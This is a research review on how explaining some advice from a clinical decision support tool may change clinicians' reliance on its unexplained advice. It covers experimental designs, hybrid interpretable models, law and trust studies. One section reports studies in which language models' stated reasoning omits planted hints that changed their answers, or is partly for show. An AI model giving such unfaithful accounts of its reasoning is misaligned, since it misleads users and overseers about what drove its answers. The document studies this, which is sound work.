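# Trust spillover from explained AI decisions to unexplained ones in the same system

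## What trust spillover means and how it would be measured

Clinical decision support systems are programs that give clinicians advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis or a drug dose. Many now run on machine-learning models whose workings users cannot follow, so developers often add explanations, such as a list of the findings that counted most or the guideline that the patient's results meet. Some advice may still come without an explanation. Trust spillover is the effect that explaining some advice may have on how people treat unexplained advice from the same system.

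An emergency department might use a tool that advises whether a patient has a blood clot in the lungs. For a routine patient, it shows "clot unlikely" and three reasons: a normal heart rate, no swelling in the legs, and no recent surgery. For a patient with cancer and long-standing lung disease, whose symptoms could have several causes, it shows "clot likely" without reasons. A doctor who has read sensible reasons all morning may follow this unexplained advice more readily than she would have followed the same advice from a tool that never gave reasons. The earlier reasons may have taught her something about the tool, but they give her no information about whether this patient has a clot.

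A tool that gives reasons for only some of its outputs is a partially explained system, and the share of outputs that come with reasons is its explanation coverage. The split can arise when a simple set of rules handles the easy patients and an opaque model handles the rest. Designers can instead refer hard cases to a person. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a tool for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in adults that refers complex patients to a senior psychiatrist, so it gives no verdict on them for a doctor to trust too much.

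### Trust, reliance and their errors

In this literature, trust is a user's belief that the system will perform well, and reliance is whether the user follows its advice. Researchers usually measure trust by asking users about it directly. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), laypeople answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses with a simulated AI assistant, rating their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each problem. Trust and reliance don't always match. A doctor may follow a tool she distrusts because she is tired, or overrule one she trusts because she knows the patient well.

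*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) used two common measures of reliance in an experiment where 300 people judged whether university students would graduate or drop out. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's suggestion, including cases where the user would have chosen the same answer alone. The switch rate excludes those cases by having users commit to an answer before they see the advice and counting only the cases where the AI disagrees. That makes it the better measure for spillover, although asking for a first answer changes the task. In this experiment, the extra step increased the acceptance of wrong advice, whereas Buçinca and colleagues had earlier found a reduction.

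Studies disagree on how closely trust and reliance go together. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped decisions by the participant's last trust rating and found correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95 between trust level and switch rate. Spillner and colleagues found only a weak correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour. Averaging over everyone at a given trust level probably explains part of the gap, because it removes most of the differences between people and between problems. A higher questionnaire score does not prove that anyone decided differently, which is a good reason to define spillover by reliance.

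Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. The doctors in *Adjust for Trust* did both. They accepted 26% of the assistant's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower, and they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Appropriate reliance is commonly defined as agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023). This definition can be harsh because it judges people by outcomes. A doctor who follows advice that was very likely to be right counts as over-relying if it turns out to be wrong. The same paper distinguishes a version that judges the strategy instead, by whether following the AI had the better expected result.

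Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error: acting on wrong advice, and missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026), a conceptual paper on evaluating clinical decision support, uses "automation bias" only for the first error and coins "AI Omission Trust" for treating a system's silence as reassurance. A missing alert is different from a missing explanation. In the difficult clot case, the doctor has the tool's advice but not the reasons for it.

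### A difference between groups

Measuring spillover requires randomly assigning doctors to three groups, because one doctor's behaviour cannot show what she would have done with a tool that never gave explanations. All three groups work through the same patient cases and receive the same advice, including the same mistakes. Researchers must grade the cases as easy or hard beforehand.

- Group A sees no explanations.
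- Group B sees explanations on the easy cases only.
- Group C sees explanations on all cases.

Spillover is reliance on the hard cases in group B minus reliance on the same cases in group A. The tool has the same track record in both groups, and the doctors see the same screen for each hard case. The groups differ only in what the doctors saw on the easy cases.

The subtraction has to be done separately for hard cases where the advice is right and hard cases where it is wrong. The following switch rates on hard cases are invented to show the arithmetic.

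| Hard cases where doctor and AI first disagree | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor switches when the AI is right | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Doctor switches when the AI is wrong | 30% | 40% | 50% |

Spillover here raises the switch rate by 10 percentage points on both right and wrong advice. Suppose the AI and the doctors at one hospital disagree in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 60 of them. Because the only answers are "clot" and "no clot", the doctor's first answer is right in the other 40. Group A ends with 58 correct decisions, 30 from switching to right advice and 28 from holding firm against wrong advice. Group B ends with 60 (36 and 24). At a second hospital, where the AI is right in only 40 of 100 disagreements, group A ends with 62 correct decisions and group B still ends with 60. The same spillover adds two correct decisions at the first hospital and removes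 two at the second, but a single switch rate pooled across right and wrong advice would rise by 10 points at both.

Pooling cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong can hide how people respond to each. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in 48% of cases when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the gain in appropriate reliance as an improved ability to tell good advice from bad.

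Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, measures the ability to tell right advice from wrong separately from the willingness to follow advice. H is the rate of following right advice, F is the rate of following wrong advice, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures the ability. The threshold for accepting advice, c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, measures willingness, and a lower c means greater willingness. With the invented numbers, d′ is nearly the same in both groups (0.52 in A and 0.51 in B), but c is 0.26 in A and 0 in B. Group B's doctors have become more willing to follow advice but no better at judging it. One would expect this pattern from a spillover of pure trust, since they have no extra information about the hard patients. If d′ rose instead, the easy-case explanations might have taught them what the tool is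 good at, which would be a more welcome kind of spillover.

### Why the usual comparison misses it

Most experiments on explanations compare group A with group C. Spillner and colleagues, for example, showed half their participants no explanations and the other half a short one with every prediction. This comparison can show whether explanations change how people treat the cases they explain, but it can't measure spillover, because neither group sees both explained and unexplained cases.

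A little algebra makes the point. On the hard cases,

C − A = (C − B) + (B − A).

The first bracket is the effect of adding explanations to the hard cases, and the second is spillover. In the invented table, each accounts for 10 of the 20 points. If group B had switched at 50% on right advice, as group A did, there would be no spillover, but the difference between A and C would still be 20 points. Comparing only A with C therefore cannot measure spillover. Comparing easy with hard cases within group B cannot measure it either, because the cases also differ in difficulty and the AI probably errs more often on the hard ones.

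Spillover can also be negative. A doctor who is used to seeing reasons may take their absence as a warning and trust the unexplained advice less than a colleague who never expected any. Group B would then show less trust than group A. A result near zero would be ambiguous, since extra trust and extra wariness could be cancelling each other out.

Subtracting A from B has a precedent outside decision support. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, put warnings on some false news headlines and compared the headlines without warnings with the same kind of headlines in a group that saw no warnings. In their second experiment, with 1,568 people, participants would consider sharing 36.2% of the untagged false headlines, compared with 29.8% in the control group, and 44.5% of the true headlines, compared with 40.9%. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's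 another doom I haven't thought about*, ran a similar comparison with 1,354 people, using "AI-Generated" labels on images. Participants who saw labels were worse at rejecting false claims that came with human-made images, most of which had no label, but showed no difference on true claims with such images. Because warnings and labels are not reasons, we can learn little from either study about the size or direction of spillover from explanations. The studies do show that marking some items can change how people treat the unmarked ones, and that the change can differ between true and false items.

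### The nearest experiments

Searches of the research literature found no experiment that compares group B with group A on the unexplained cases. The searches did not cover PubMed, the main index of medical journals, so a clinical trial of this kind may exist. Three experiments come close to making this comparison.

*Adjust for Trust* comes closest to measuring spillover. One group never saw explanations, one always did, and one saw them only when the participant's last trust rating was 4 or lower. Each group had 30 people for the science questions and 20 doctors for the diagnoses, and each participant worked through 30 problems. At the low-trust moments, when the third group got its explanations, under-reliance was 13 to 31% lower than in the group that never saw any. Srinivasan and Thomason did not run a significance test across all interactions because the AI behaves identically in these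 two groups whenever trust is not low. The study leaves open whether the people also behave identically at those moments, which is the spillover question. Its data would not easily answer it, because the third group's explanations depended on the participant's trust rather than the difficulty of the case. That group's unexplained cases are therefore the ones where the participant already trusted the assistant, perhaps because of an earlier explanation.

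*Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) tested AI recommendations on a simulated smartwatch with 44 people. In one condition, the explanation opened automatically when the AI's confidence was low and stayed behind a button when it was high, roughly the reverse of the clot tool. The paper reports acceptance for that condition as a whole, but not separately for the recommendations whose explanation stayed hidden. Every participant also went through all four conditions, including the one without explanations, so if trust does spill over, it would have affected that baseline too. The study varied the order of the conditions, which spreads this effect across them but doesn't remove it.

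In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one group received a randomly chosen type of help on each question, so chance determined whether they saw an explanation. This is a cleaner design than triggering explanations based on trust or confidence. But none of the experiment's six conditions gave people recommendations without explanations throughout, so there is no group A.

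The missing experiment could use existing techniques but would need more people than these studies had. Suppose it were designed to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in how often doctors switch to wrong advice. By a standard calculation, each group would need about 350 disagreements with wrong advice on hard cases, and more after adjusting for the fact that each doctor contributes several. Twenty doctors with 30 problems each make 600 decisions. If the assistant is right 71% of the time, as in *Adjust for Trust*, only about 174 of those decisions involve wrong advice, and that count still includes easy cases.

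### From an explanation to a changed decision

Without a direct test, the case for spillover depends on a series of steps that researchers have mostly studied one at a time. If one step fails, a strong effect at another cannot make up for it.

1. Explanations raise trust in the system that shows them. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) discusses this under the name "explainability-trust hypothesis", which it takes from Kästner and colleagues. It also points out that explanations can expose faults and so lower trust.
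2. The added trust lasts into the next case that comes without an explanation.
3. It extends from easy cases to hard ones. This is likelier if users hold system-wide trust, a single level for the whole tool, than if they hold component-specific trust, with a separate level for each part.
4. Users do not take the missing explanation as a warning, or at least not so strongly that the wariness cancels the trust.
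5. The remaining trust changes what they do. Whether their decisions get better or worse then depends on how often the bare advice is right in the cases where they would otherwise have overruled it.

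## How a system comes to explain easy cases and not hard ones

How often a system's unexplained advice is right depends on which cases it leaves unexplained, which in turn depends on its design. The clearest example is the hybrid interpretable model. A model simple enough to read, such as a short list of if-then rules, decides every case it covers, and an opaque "black box" model decides the rest. Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, compares this to a hospital where a resident or nurse diagnoses patients with "textbook" symptoms and passes irregular ones to experienced doctors.

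In a hybrid, the reason on the screen is the rule that produced the answer. Most explanations of black boxes instead come from a second program that approximates afterwards, sometimes badly, how the model reached its answer. A hybrid's user therefore gets an exact reason for some patients and none for others.

### Routing a case

Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, define a hybrid by a simple model s, a complex model c and a region Ω of cases that the simple model handles:

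f(x) = s(x) if x is in Ω, and c(x) otherwise.

Transparency is the probability that a case falls in Ω, or in practice the share of cases that go to the interpretable part. It equals explanation coverage unless someone adds a separate explanation to the black box's answers. It ranges from 0 for a pure black box to 1 for a pure rule list.

Wang gives an example learned from a public dataset on heart disease. It handles a patient in this order:

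1. If the patient is under 35 with a maximum heart rate of at least 178, the answer is "heart disease". The answer is the same for a patient with cholesterol of at least 234, an abnormal heart scan and a count of one or more on a measure of the major blood vessels.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is over 40 and has any chest pain type except type 4, the dataset's code for no symptoms, the answer is "no heart disease".
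3. Otherwise, the black box answers.

A man of 52 with type 2 chest pain and cholesterol of 210 gets "no heart disease" at the second step, and the system shows the matching rule as the reason. A woman of 58 with cholesterol of 220 and no symptoms matches no rule, so she gets the black box's answer without an explanation. Some patients match rules at both steps. The system uses the first match, and unless the designers add a warning, the doctor won't learn that another rule gave the opposite answer.

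Readable rules are not always sensible, but a cardiologist can question a rule only if she can see it. She might question the first one, since a healthy young heart can reach 178 beats a minute during exercise.

### Why the rules end up with the easier cases

Nobody has to sort the patients by hand. Wang's training method starts with no rules and searches for the set that gives the lowest value of

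error + θ₁ × (number of rules) − θ₂ × transparency.

Error is the share of cases that the whole hybrid gets wrong. The designer chooses the two weights. A larger θ₁ favours shorter rule sets, and a larger θ₂ favours explaining more cases. Suppose θ₁ is 0.005 and θ₂ is 0.05. A new rule that covers another 20% of patients gains 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010 for transparency and loses 0.005 for length, so the search will favour it if it raises the error rate by less than half a percentage point. The rules therefore come to cover the groups where they are about as accurate as the black box, but not those where they would be much less accurate.

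In a hybrid model, simple rules decide some cases and a black box decides the rest. The share that rules can decide without losing accuracy varies widely. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, predicted from survey answers whether a young person would commit an offence. Two rules decided 80.0% of the test cases, and the hybrid was right 90.6% of the time, against 90.4% for the black box alone. Accuracy dropped quickly when rules decided more cases than that. In Wang's experiments, rules could decide about 90% of credit card cases without losing accuracy, but the limit for predicting which diabetes patients would return to hospital was between 10% and 26%, depending on the black box. A medical hybrid could therefore leave most of its advice unexplained.

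The split can also shift when developers retrain the system. Ferry and colleagues reran two earlier methods with the same settings but different random starting points, and got quite different levels of transparency. Their own method lets the designer set a minimum level of transparency. On two of their three datasets, it reached about 70% without losing accuracy compared with the black box.

Explained cases can still be hard, because Wang's formula has no term for difficulty. It rewards rules for matching the black box, and they can match it on patients whose outcomes both models predict little better than chance.

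One of Wang's examples probably reverses the usual pattern. A neural network used a week of activity on online appeals for medical expenses to predict which would fail, and was right 96% of the time. The rules could use only what was known at launch. A hybrid in which the rules decided 82% of the appeals and the network decided the rest was right 77% of the time. If the network's errors were spread evenly, it was right on 96% of its share and the rules on only 73% of theirs. Even if all the network's errors fell in its 18% of the appeals, it would have been right on about 78% of them, and the rules on about 77% of the others. The explained cases were almost certainly the less reliable ones, because the designer had the rules decide far more appeals than they could without lowering accuracy.

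A variant from Ferry and colleagues separates easy cases from hard ones more deliberately. It first trains the rules to find a region where the task is simple, then trains the black box with extra weight on the remaining cases. This raised the black box's accuracy on those cases by up to 2.27 percentage points. When few cases were left, very heavy weighting sometimes backfired because the black box fitted the training data too closely.

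Patients whose decisions go unexplained may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to difficulty. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) compared four hybrid methods on three standard datasets and found that some demographic groups were sent to the black box much more often than others, mainly at intermediate levels of transparency. Simple constraints reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy. If trust spillover exists, these groups would be more exposed to it, whether it helps or harms them.

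Hybrids remain mostly a research topic. Ferry and colleagues called them under-used in 2023, and new methods keep appearing. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (2026), for example, uses decision trees and keeps the black box for the parts of the data where no simple model is accurate.

### Explanations above a threshold or on request

A designer can also have one model decide every case but explain only some of its decisions. With confidence gating, the system shows reasons only when the model's confidence passes a threshold, such as 90%. This might save a busy doctor reading time, or spare her the weak reasons the system may generate for an uncertain answer.

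Gating separates easy cases from hard ones only if the confidence scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. If the model is overconfident, many of its mistakes will come with explanations. Moving the threshold changes how many cases are explained but not the advice itself, whereas sending more cases to the rules in a hybrid system can change the advice. Gating is therefore the most convenient design for the missing experiment, because researchers could create group B by switching off the explanation panel on hard cases.

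Wang and Lin combine the two ideas in a second kind of hybrid. Its simple model computes a weighted score for each case. A score above an upper threshold gives a positive answer, and a score below a lower threshold gives a negative one. The black box handles the cases in between, where the simple model is less certain. In their model of whether Yelp reviews of doctors are useful, the thresholds were 0.82 and 0.16.

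When a system explains its advice only on request, the user chooses which cases are explained. A doctor may ask for an explanation only when the advice surprises her, so the explained cases could be mostly hard ones or mostly disagreements. Two doctors using the same tool could then see very different sets of explanations. Spillover is also hard to measure, because a doctor who asks for many explanations probably differs in other ways from one who asks for few. The smartwatch experiment in *Less or More* mixed both designs.

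### The stated reasoning of language models

Many language models now write a chain of thought, a text that works through the question, before they answer. Some providers hide this text or show only a summary, so a user may get an answer with few or no reasons even though the model produced pages of them.

A model's visible answer can leave out something important that influenced it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, a keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Keyword searches are crude, but gaps this large are unlikely to come from the method alone.

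Reasoning is called faithful when it reflects what actually produced the answer. Unfaithful reasoning is in one respect worse than none, because the user has no sign that anything is missing. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested for faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Compared with their rates on MMLU, a broad exam, Claude mentioned hints 44% less often and R1 32% less often on GPQA, a harder set of graduate-level science questions.

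These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice as high, which he attributes to more explicit hints, a more generous judge and possible updates to the model. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the measure itself. They argue that any short account of a large computation must be incomplete, so a text may omit a hint without being unfaithful. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

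Some later work also links harder questions to less faithful reasoning. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) found that unfaithfulness rose with problem difficulty and also rose on unfamiliar kinds of problem. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that when a model was more uncertain about its final answer, the step from its reasoning to that answer tended to be less faithful, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. But the same paper found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers, so even a doctor who could detect unfaithful reasoning could not rely on it to find mistakes.

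Two other studies point the opposite way. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still reasoning. They compared these predictions with those of a second language model that could read only the text. On easy MMLU questions, the classifiers could often predict the answer long before the second model could, so much of the written reasoning was for show. On the harder GPQA questions, the two sets of predictions improved at more similar rates. The difference between these rates, where 0 means they were equal, was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS-120B.

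Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, corrupted one step and made the model continue from there. When they changed a number or an operation in the reasoning for school maths problems, Google's Gemma-2-9B ended with a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time, compared with 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic. The written steps affected the answer much more when the model could not easily solve the problem without them. Jia and Mu tested only small models, and one of these, trained specifically for reasoning, followed the corrupted steps much less often.

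The two sets of results can both be true. A model may need its written steps to solve a hard question and still fail to mention a hint that decided its answer. Hint tests check whether the text leaves out an influence on the answer, while the other two studies test whether the answer was settled before the text was written and whether it depends on the text. None of this shows that language models explain easy cases well and hard cases badly. Users usually see some text in both kinds of case, so they are more like group C than group B, unless the provider hides the reasoning for some answers.

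### What the law requires

Neither the EU nor the US has a general rule that a clinical tool must give reasons for every piece of advice. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many medical ones, to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are the organisations using the system, such as hospitals. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. A provider can meet much of this with a manual, and the article does not require the system to explain its advice for each patient.

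Article 86 gives a person seriously affected by an individual decision the right to ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, so it excludes a diagnostic tool that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. Even where the right applies, the patient receives the explanation after the decision, too late to affect how the doctor used the AI's advice.

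An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has delayed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 13. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026), the duties now start on December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which is where the original Act placed medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and its original start date was August 2, 2026. It probably has little force before December 2027, because it depends on the high-risk category whose rules the amendment delayed.

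Under US law, clinical decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets clinicians "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on any of them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, recommends providing a plain-language account of how the software works and how its developers validated it, along with the patient information each recommendation is based on, but does not require a faithful trace of the model's computation.

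Because the condition includes the word "any", a tool that lets clinicians review the basis of 70% of its recommendations would seem to fail it on the other 30%. The FDA regulates a tool that fails the condition as a device, and can authorise it without requiring reasons for each output.

| Rule | Who gets the information | Reasons for an individual decision? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Not required |
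| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person, on request | Required for most Annex III uses |
| FDA exemption | The clinician | A reviewable basis, but only as a condition of avoiding device regulation |

### Judging the system by its explained cases

Suppose a tool explains 70% of its cases, and is right on 95% of those and 75% of those it leaves unexplained. These numbers are invented, but they describe a hybrid or confidence-gated tool that works as its designers hoped.

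| | Cases per 1,000 | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | 700 | 95% | 35 |
| Unexplained | 300 | 75% | 75 |
| All | 1,000 | 89% | 110 |

A doctor who judges the tool by its explained cases will expect 95% accuracy everywhere and overestimate its accuracy on the unexplained cases by 20 percentage points. She will expect 15 errors among those 300 cases instead of the actual 75. If she reads the manual and it gives only the overall accuracy of 89%, as a provider might to satisfy Article 13, her estimate for the unexplained cases will still be 14 points too high. She needs separate figures for explained and unexplained cases.

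This selection effect comes from the cases themselves, whether or not the explanations are persuasive. It leads the doctor into a mistake only if she judges one kind of case by her impression of the other. The effect can also run in the opposite direction. In Wang's fundraising example, someone who judged the hybrid by its explained predictions would probably have underestimated how well the neural network did on the rest.

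Overestimating a tool's accuracy does not always lead to worse decisions. A doctor might believe that a tool is 95% accurate on 300 unexplained cases when it is 75% accurate. If she always follows it, she gets 225 cases right. That is 15 more than she would get alone if she were right 70% of the time, but 15 fewer than if she were right 80% of the time. When she and the tool disagree on a yes-or-no case and their errors are independent, she should side with whichever is more likely to be right. Her overestimate therefore misleads her only when her own chance of being right is between 75% and 95%.

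## Why explanations raise trust in the system that gives them

Explanations might also make a doctor think better of a tool than she would if it gave the same answers without them. When she reads three sensible reasons for "clot unlikely", she may conclude that this patient has no clot, or that the tool is good at finding clots. Only the second conclusion can carry over to another patient for whom the tool gives advice without reasons.

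### What an explanation might do

According to the checking account of trust, users test each explanation against what they know. If a doctor reads "no recent surgery" but remembers that the patient had a hip replacement last month, she rejects the advice. If the reasons match what she knows, she accepts it. Explanations should therefore lead people to follow right advice more and wrong advice less, which raises d′, the measure of how well they tell the two apart. Advice without an explanation gives them nothing to test, so their trust in it should rise little. A doctor who has checked forty explanations and found no fault has still learned something about the tool, but mostly about how it handles routine patients.

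According to the competence-signal account, users rarely test explanations. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people "develop heuristics about the competence of the AI partner overall". They start from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, habitual thinking from slow, effortful thinking. Checking every explanation takes effort, so people settle on a rule of thumb, such as following the tool unless something looks odd. Giving reasons counts in the tool's favour, whatever the reasons are. If so, explanations should make people follow the tool's advice more, whether it is right or wrong. Because the rule of thumb is about the whole system, it should also cover advice given without reasons.

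A third possibility is that a fluent explanation persuades users who have not checked it that one answer is right, without improving their opinion of the system that produced it.

| | Right advice, explained | Wrong advice, explained | Opinion of the system | Unexplained advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Followed more | Followed less | Changes slowly | Little change |
| Competence signal | Followed more | Followed more | Rises | Followed more |
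| Persuasion about the case | Followed more | Followed more | No change | No change |

Only the competence signal predicts strong spillover. But it makes the same predictions as persuasion for explained cases, which are what most experiments measure. To separate the two, researchers have to ask people what they think of the system or observe how they respond to its unexplained advice.

### Evidence that users do not check

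Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by listing how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else, an error participants could have caught by looking at the photograph. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its suggestion and explanation straight away picked the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people who worked without the AI.

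The researchers then tried cognitive forcing, adding a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. One design hid the AI's suggestion behind a button, another had participants give their own answer first, and a third made them wait 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, and the share who followed its mistake fell from 64% to 48%.

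Accuracy across all the meals was 57% with forcing and 56% without, so people must have done worse with forcing when the AI was right. Their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to about 67%. Forcing reduced over-reliance partly by making people more reluctant to follow any advice.

Participants also rated the forcing designs less favorably, though the difference was smaller than the paper's summary suggests. On a five-point scale, they rated these designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64). Their ratings of trust and willingness to use the system were slightly lower, but those differences could be due to chance. The drop in trust was clearer among people who enjoy effortful thinking (from 3.89 to 3.56), who were also the people forcing helped most.

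This experiment is weaker evidence for the competence signal than it first appears, because every version of the AI came with explanations. The results therefore cannot show that the explanations caused the over-reliance. A suggestion without an explanation might have misled just as many people. Forcing may also work by getting people to form their own answer, without making them read the explanation any more carefully. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bansal and colleagues (2021) for the claim that the mere presence of explanations raises trust.

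An explanation without real content is a more direct test of whether trust comes from checking, because it gives the user nothing to check. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues) cites Eiband and colleagues (2019) as evidence that an explanation can convince people regardless of what it says, and Lockey and colleagues (2021) for the finding that even nonsensical explanations can lead people to trust an inaccurate system. If empty explanations raise trust, checking cannot fully explain why explanations have this effect.

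Longer explanations from a language model do not seem to persuade people more than short ones. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people act as hiring managers. A hidden formula determined the right decision from each applicant's scores for education, experience and personality fit, with the most weight on personality fit. For the first 20 applicants, participants and the AI saw only education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not. Participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again. One group saw no reasoning with the recommendation, another saw one line of argument, and a third saw three.

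| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participant knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra information, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Brief and extensive reasoning had almost the same effect, which fits the idea that people respond more to the presence of reasoning than to its substance. Reasoning also raised agreement most in the second half, when it left out the most important fact about each applicant. Someone checking the reasoning carefully should have found it less convincing because of the omission.

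The loss from "crowding out" is harder to interpret. Participants who saw reasoning did slightly better in the first half, where following the AI was a good idea, so they had less room to improve. The paper's title also uses "trust" to mean agreement with the AI, so the results don't show whether participants thought more highly of the AI or found its separate arguments convincing.

### The same people with and without explanations

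In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to that of someone using a partially explained system. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictitious AI called Theta. Each participant saw eight answers, one for each combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

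The first two columns of figures below are the rates at which participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two are d′ and the threshold c, both calculated from those rates. A lower c means people were more willing to agree. Pooling everyone's answers makes these values rough.

| Shown with Theta's answer | Agree when right | Agree when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
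| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative values of d′ arose because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers sounded more plausible than its right ones.

Explanations mainly made people more willing to agree. They may also have made people slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the change in d′ is small enough to be due to chance. Sources improved this ability and barely changed people's willingness to agree.

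Each participant saw answers with and without explanations from the same system, so any spillover would have affected the unexplained answers too, as in the smartwatch experiment. The 11-point rise on right answers and the 4.6-point rise on wrong ones are therefore effects on the explained answers beyond any spillover. The researchers did not measure what participants thought of Theta in general.

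### When users do check

People can use the content of an explanation if checking it is easy enough. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people often over-rely on AI because they have weighed the effort of checking against the benefit of a right answer and decided, perhaps reasonably, that checking is not worth it.

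A simple version of this idea fits in one line. Let q be the chance that the advice is wrong, L the loss from following wrong advice, and V the effort of checking it with the help of the explanation. Let D be the effort of solving the problem alone, which is the only way to check advice that has no explanation. If checking always catches an error, an explanation turns a blind follower into a checker only when

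V < qL < D.

Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a user would spend up to ten minutes to avoid a mistake, so her expected loss from following it unchecked, qL, is two minutes. If the problem takes one minute to solve, she will solve it herself with or without an explanation. If it takes ten minutes and the explanation takes eight to check, she will follow the AI unchecked either way. The explanation changes her behaviour if the problem takes ten minutes and the check takes one, because she will then check the explanation instead of following the AI unchecked.

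Vasconcelos and colleagues think earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, people may have to read a passage anyway to judge an AI's answer about it.

In five experiments, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice in harder mazes, but made no difference in easy ones. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced this over-reliance more, and so did higher pay for correct answers. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

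These results rule out the strongest version of the competence-signal account, in which an explanation's content never matters. But maze solutions are unusually easy to check, because everything needed to confirm a route is on the screen. The doctor can confirm that her patient's heart rate is normal, but she can't as easily confirm that a normal heart rate and two other findings are enough to rule out a clot.

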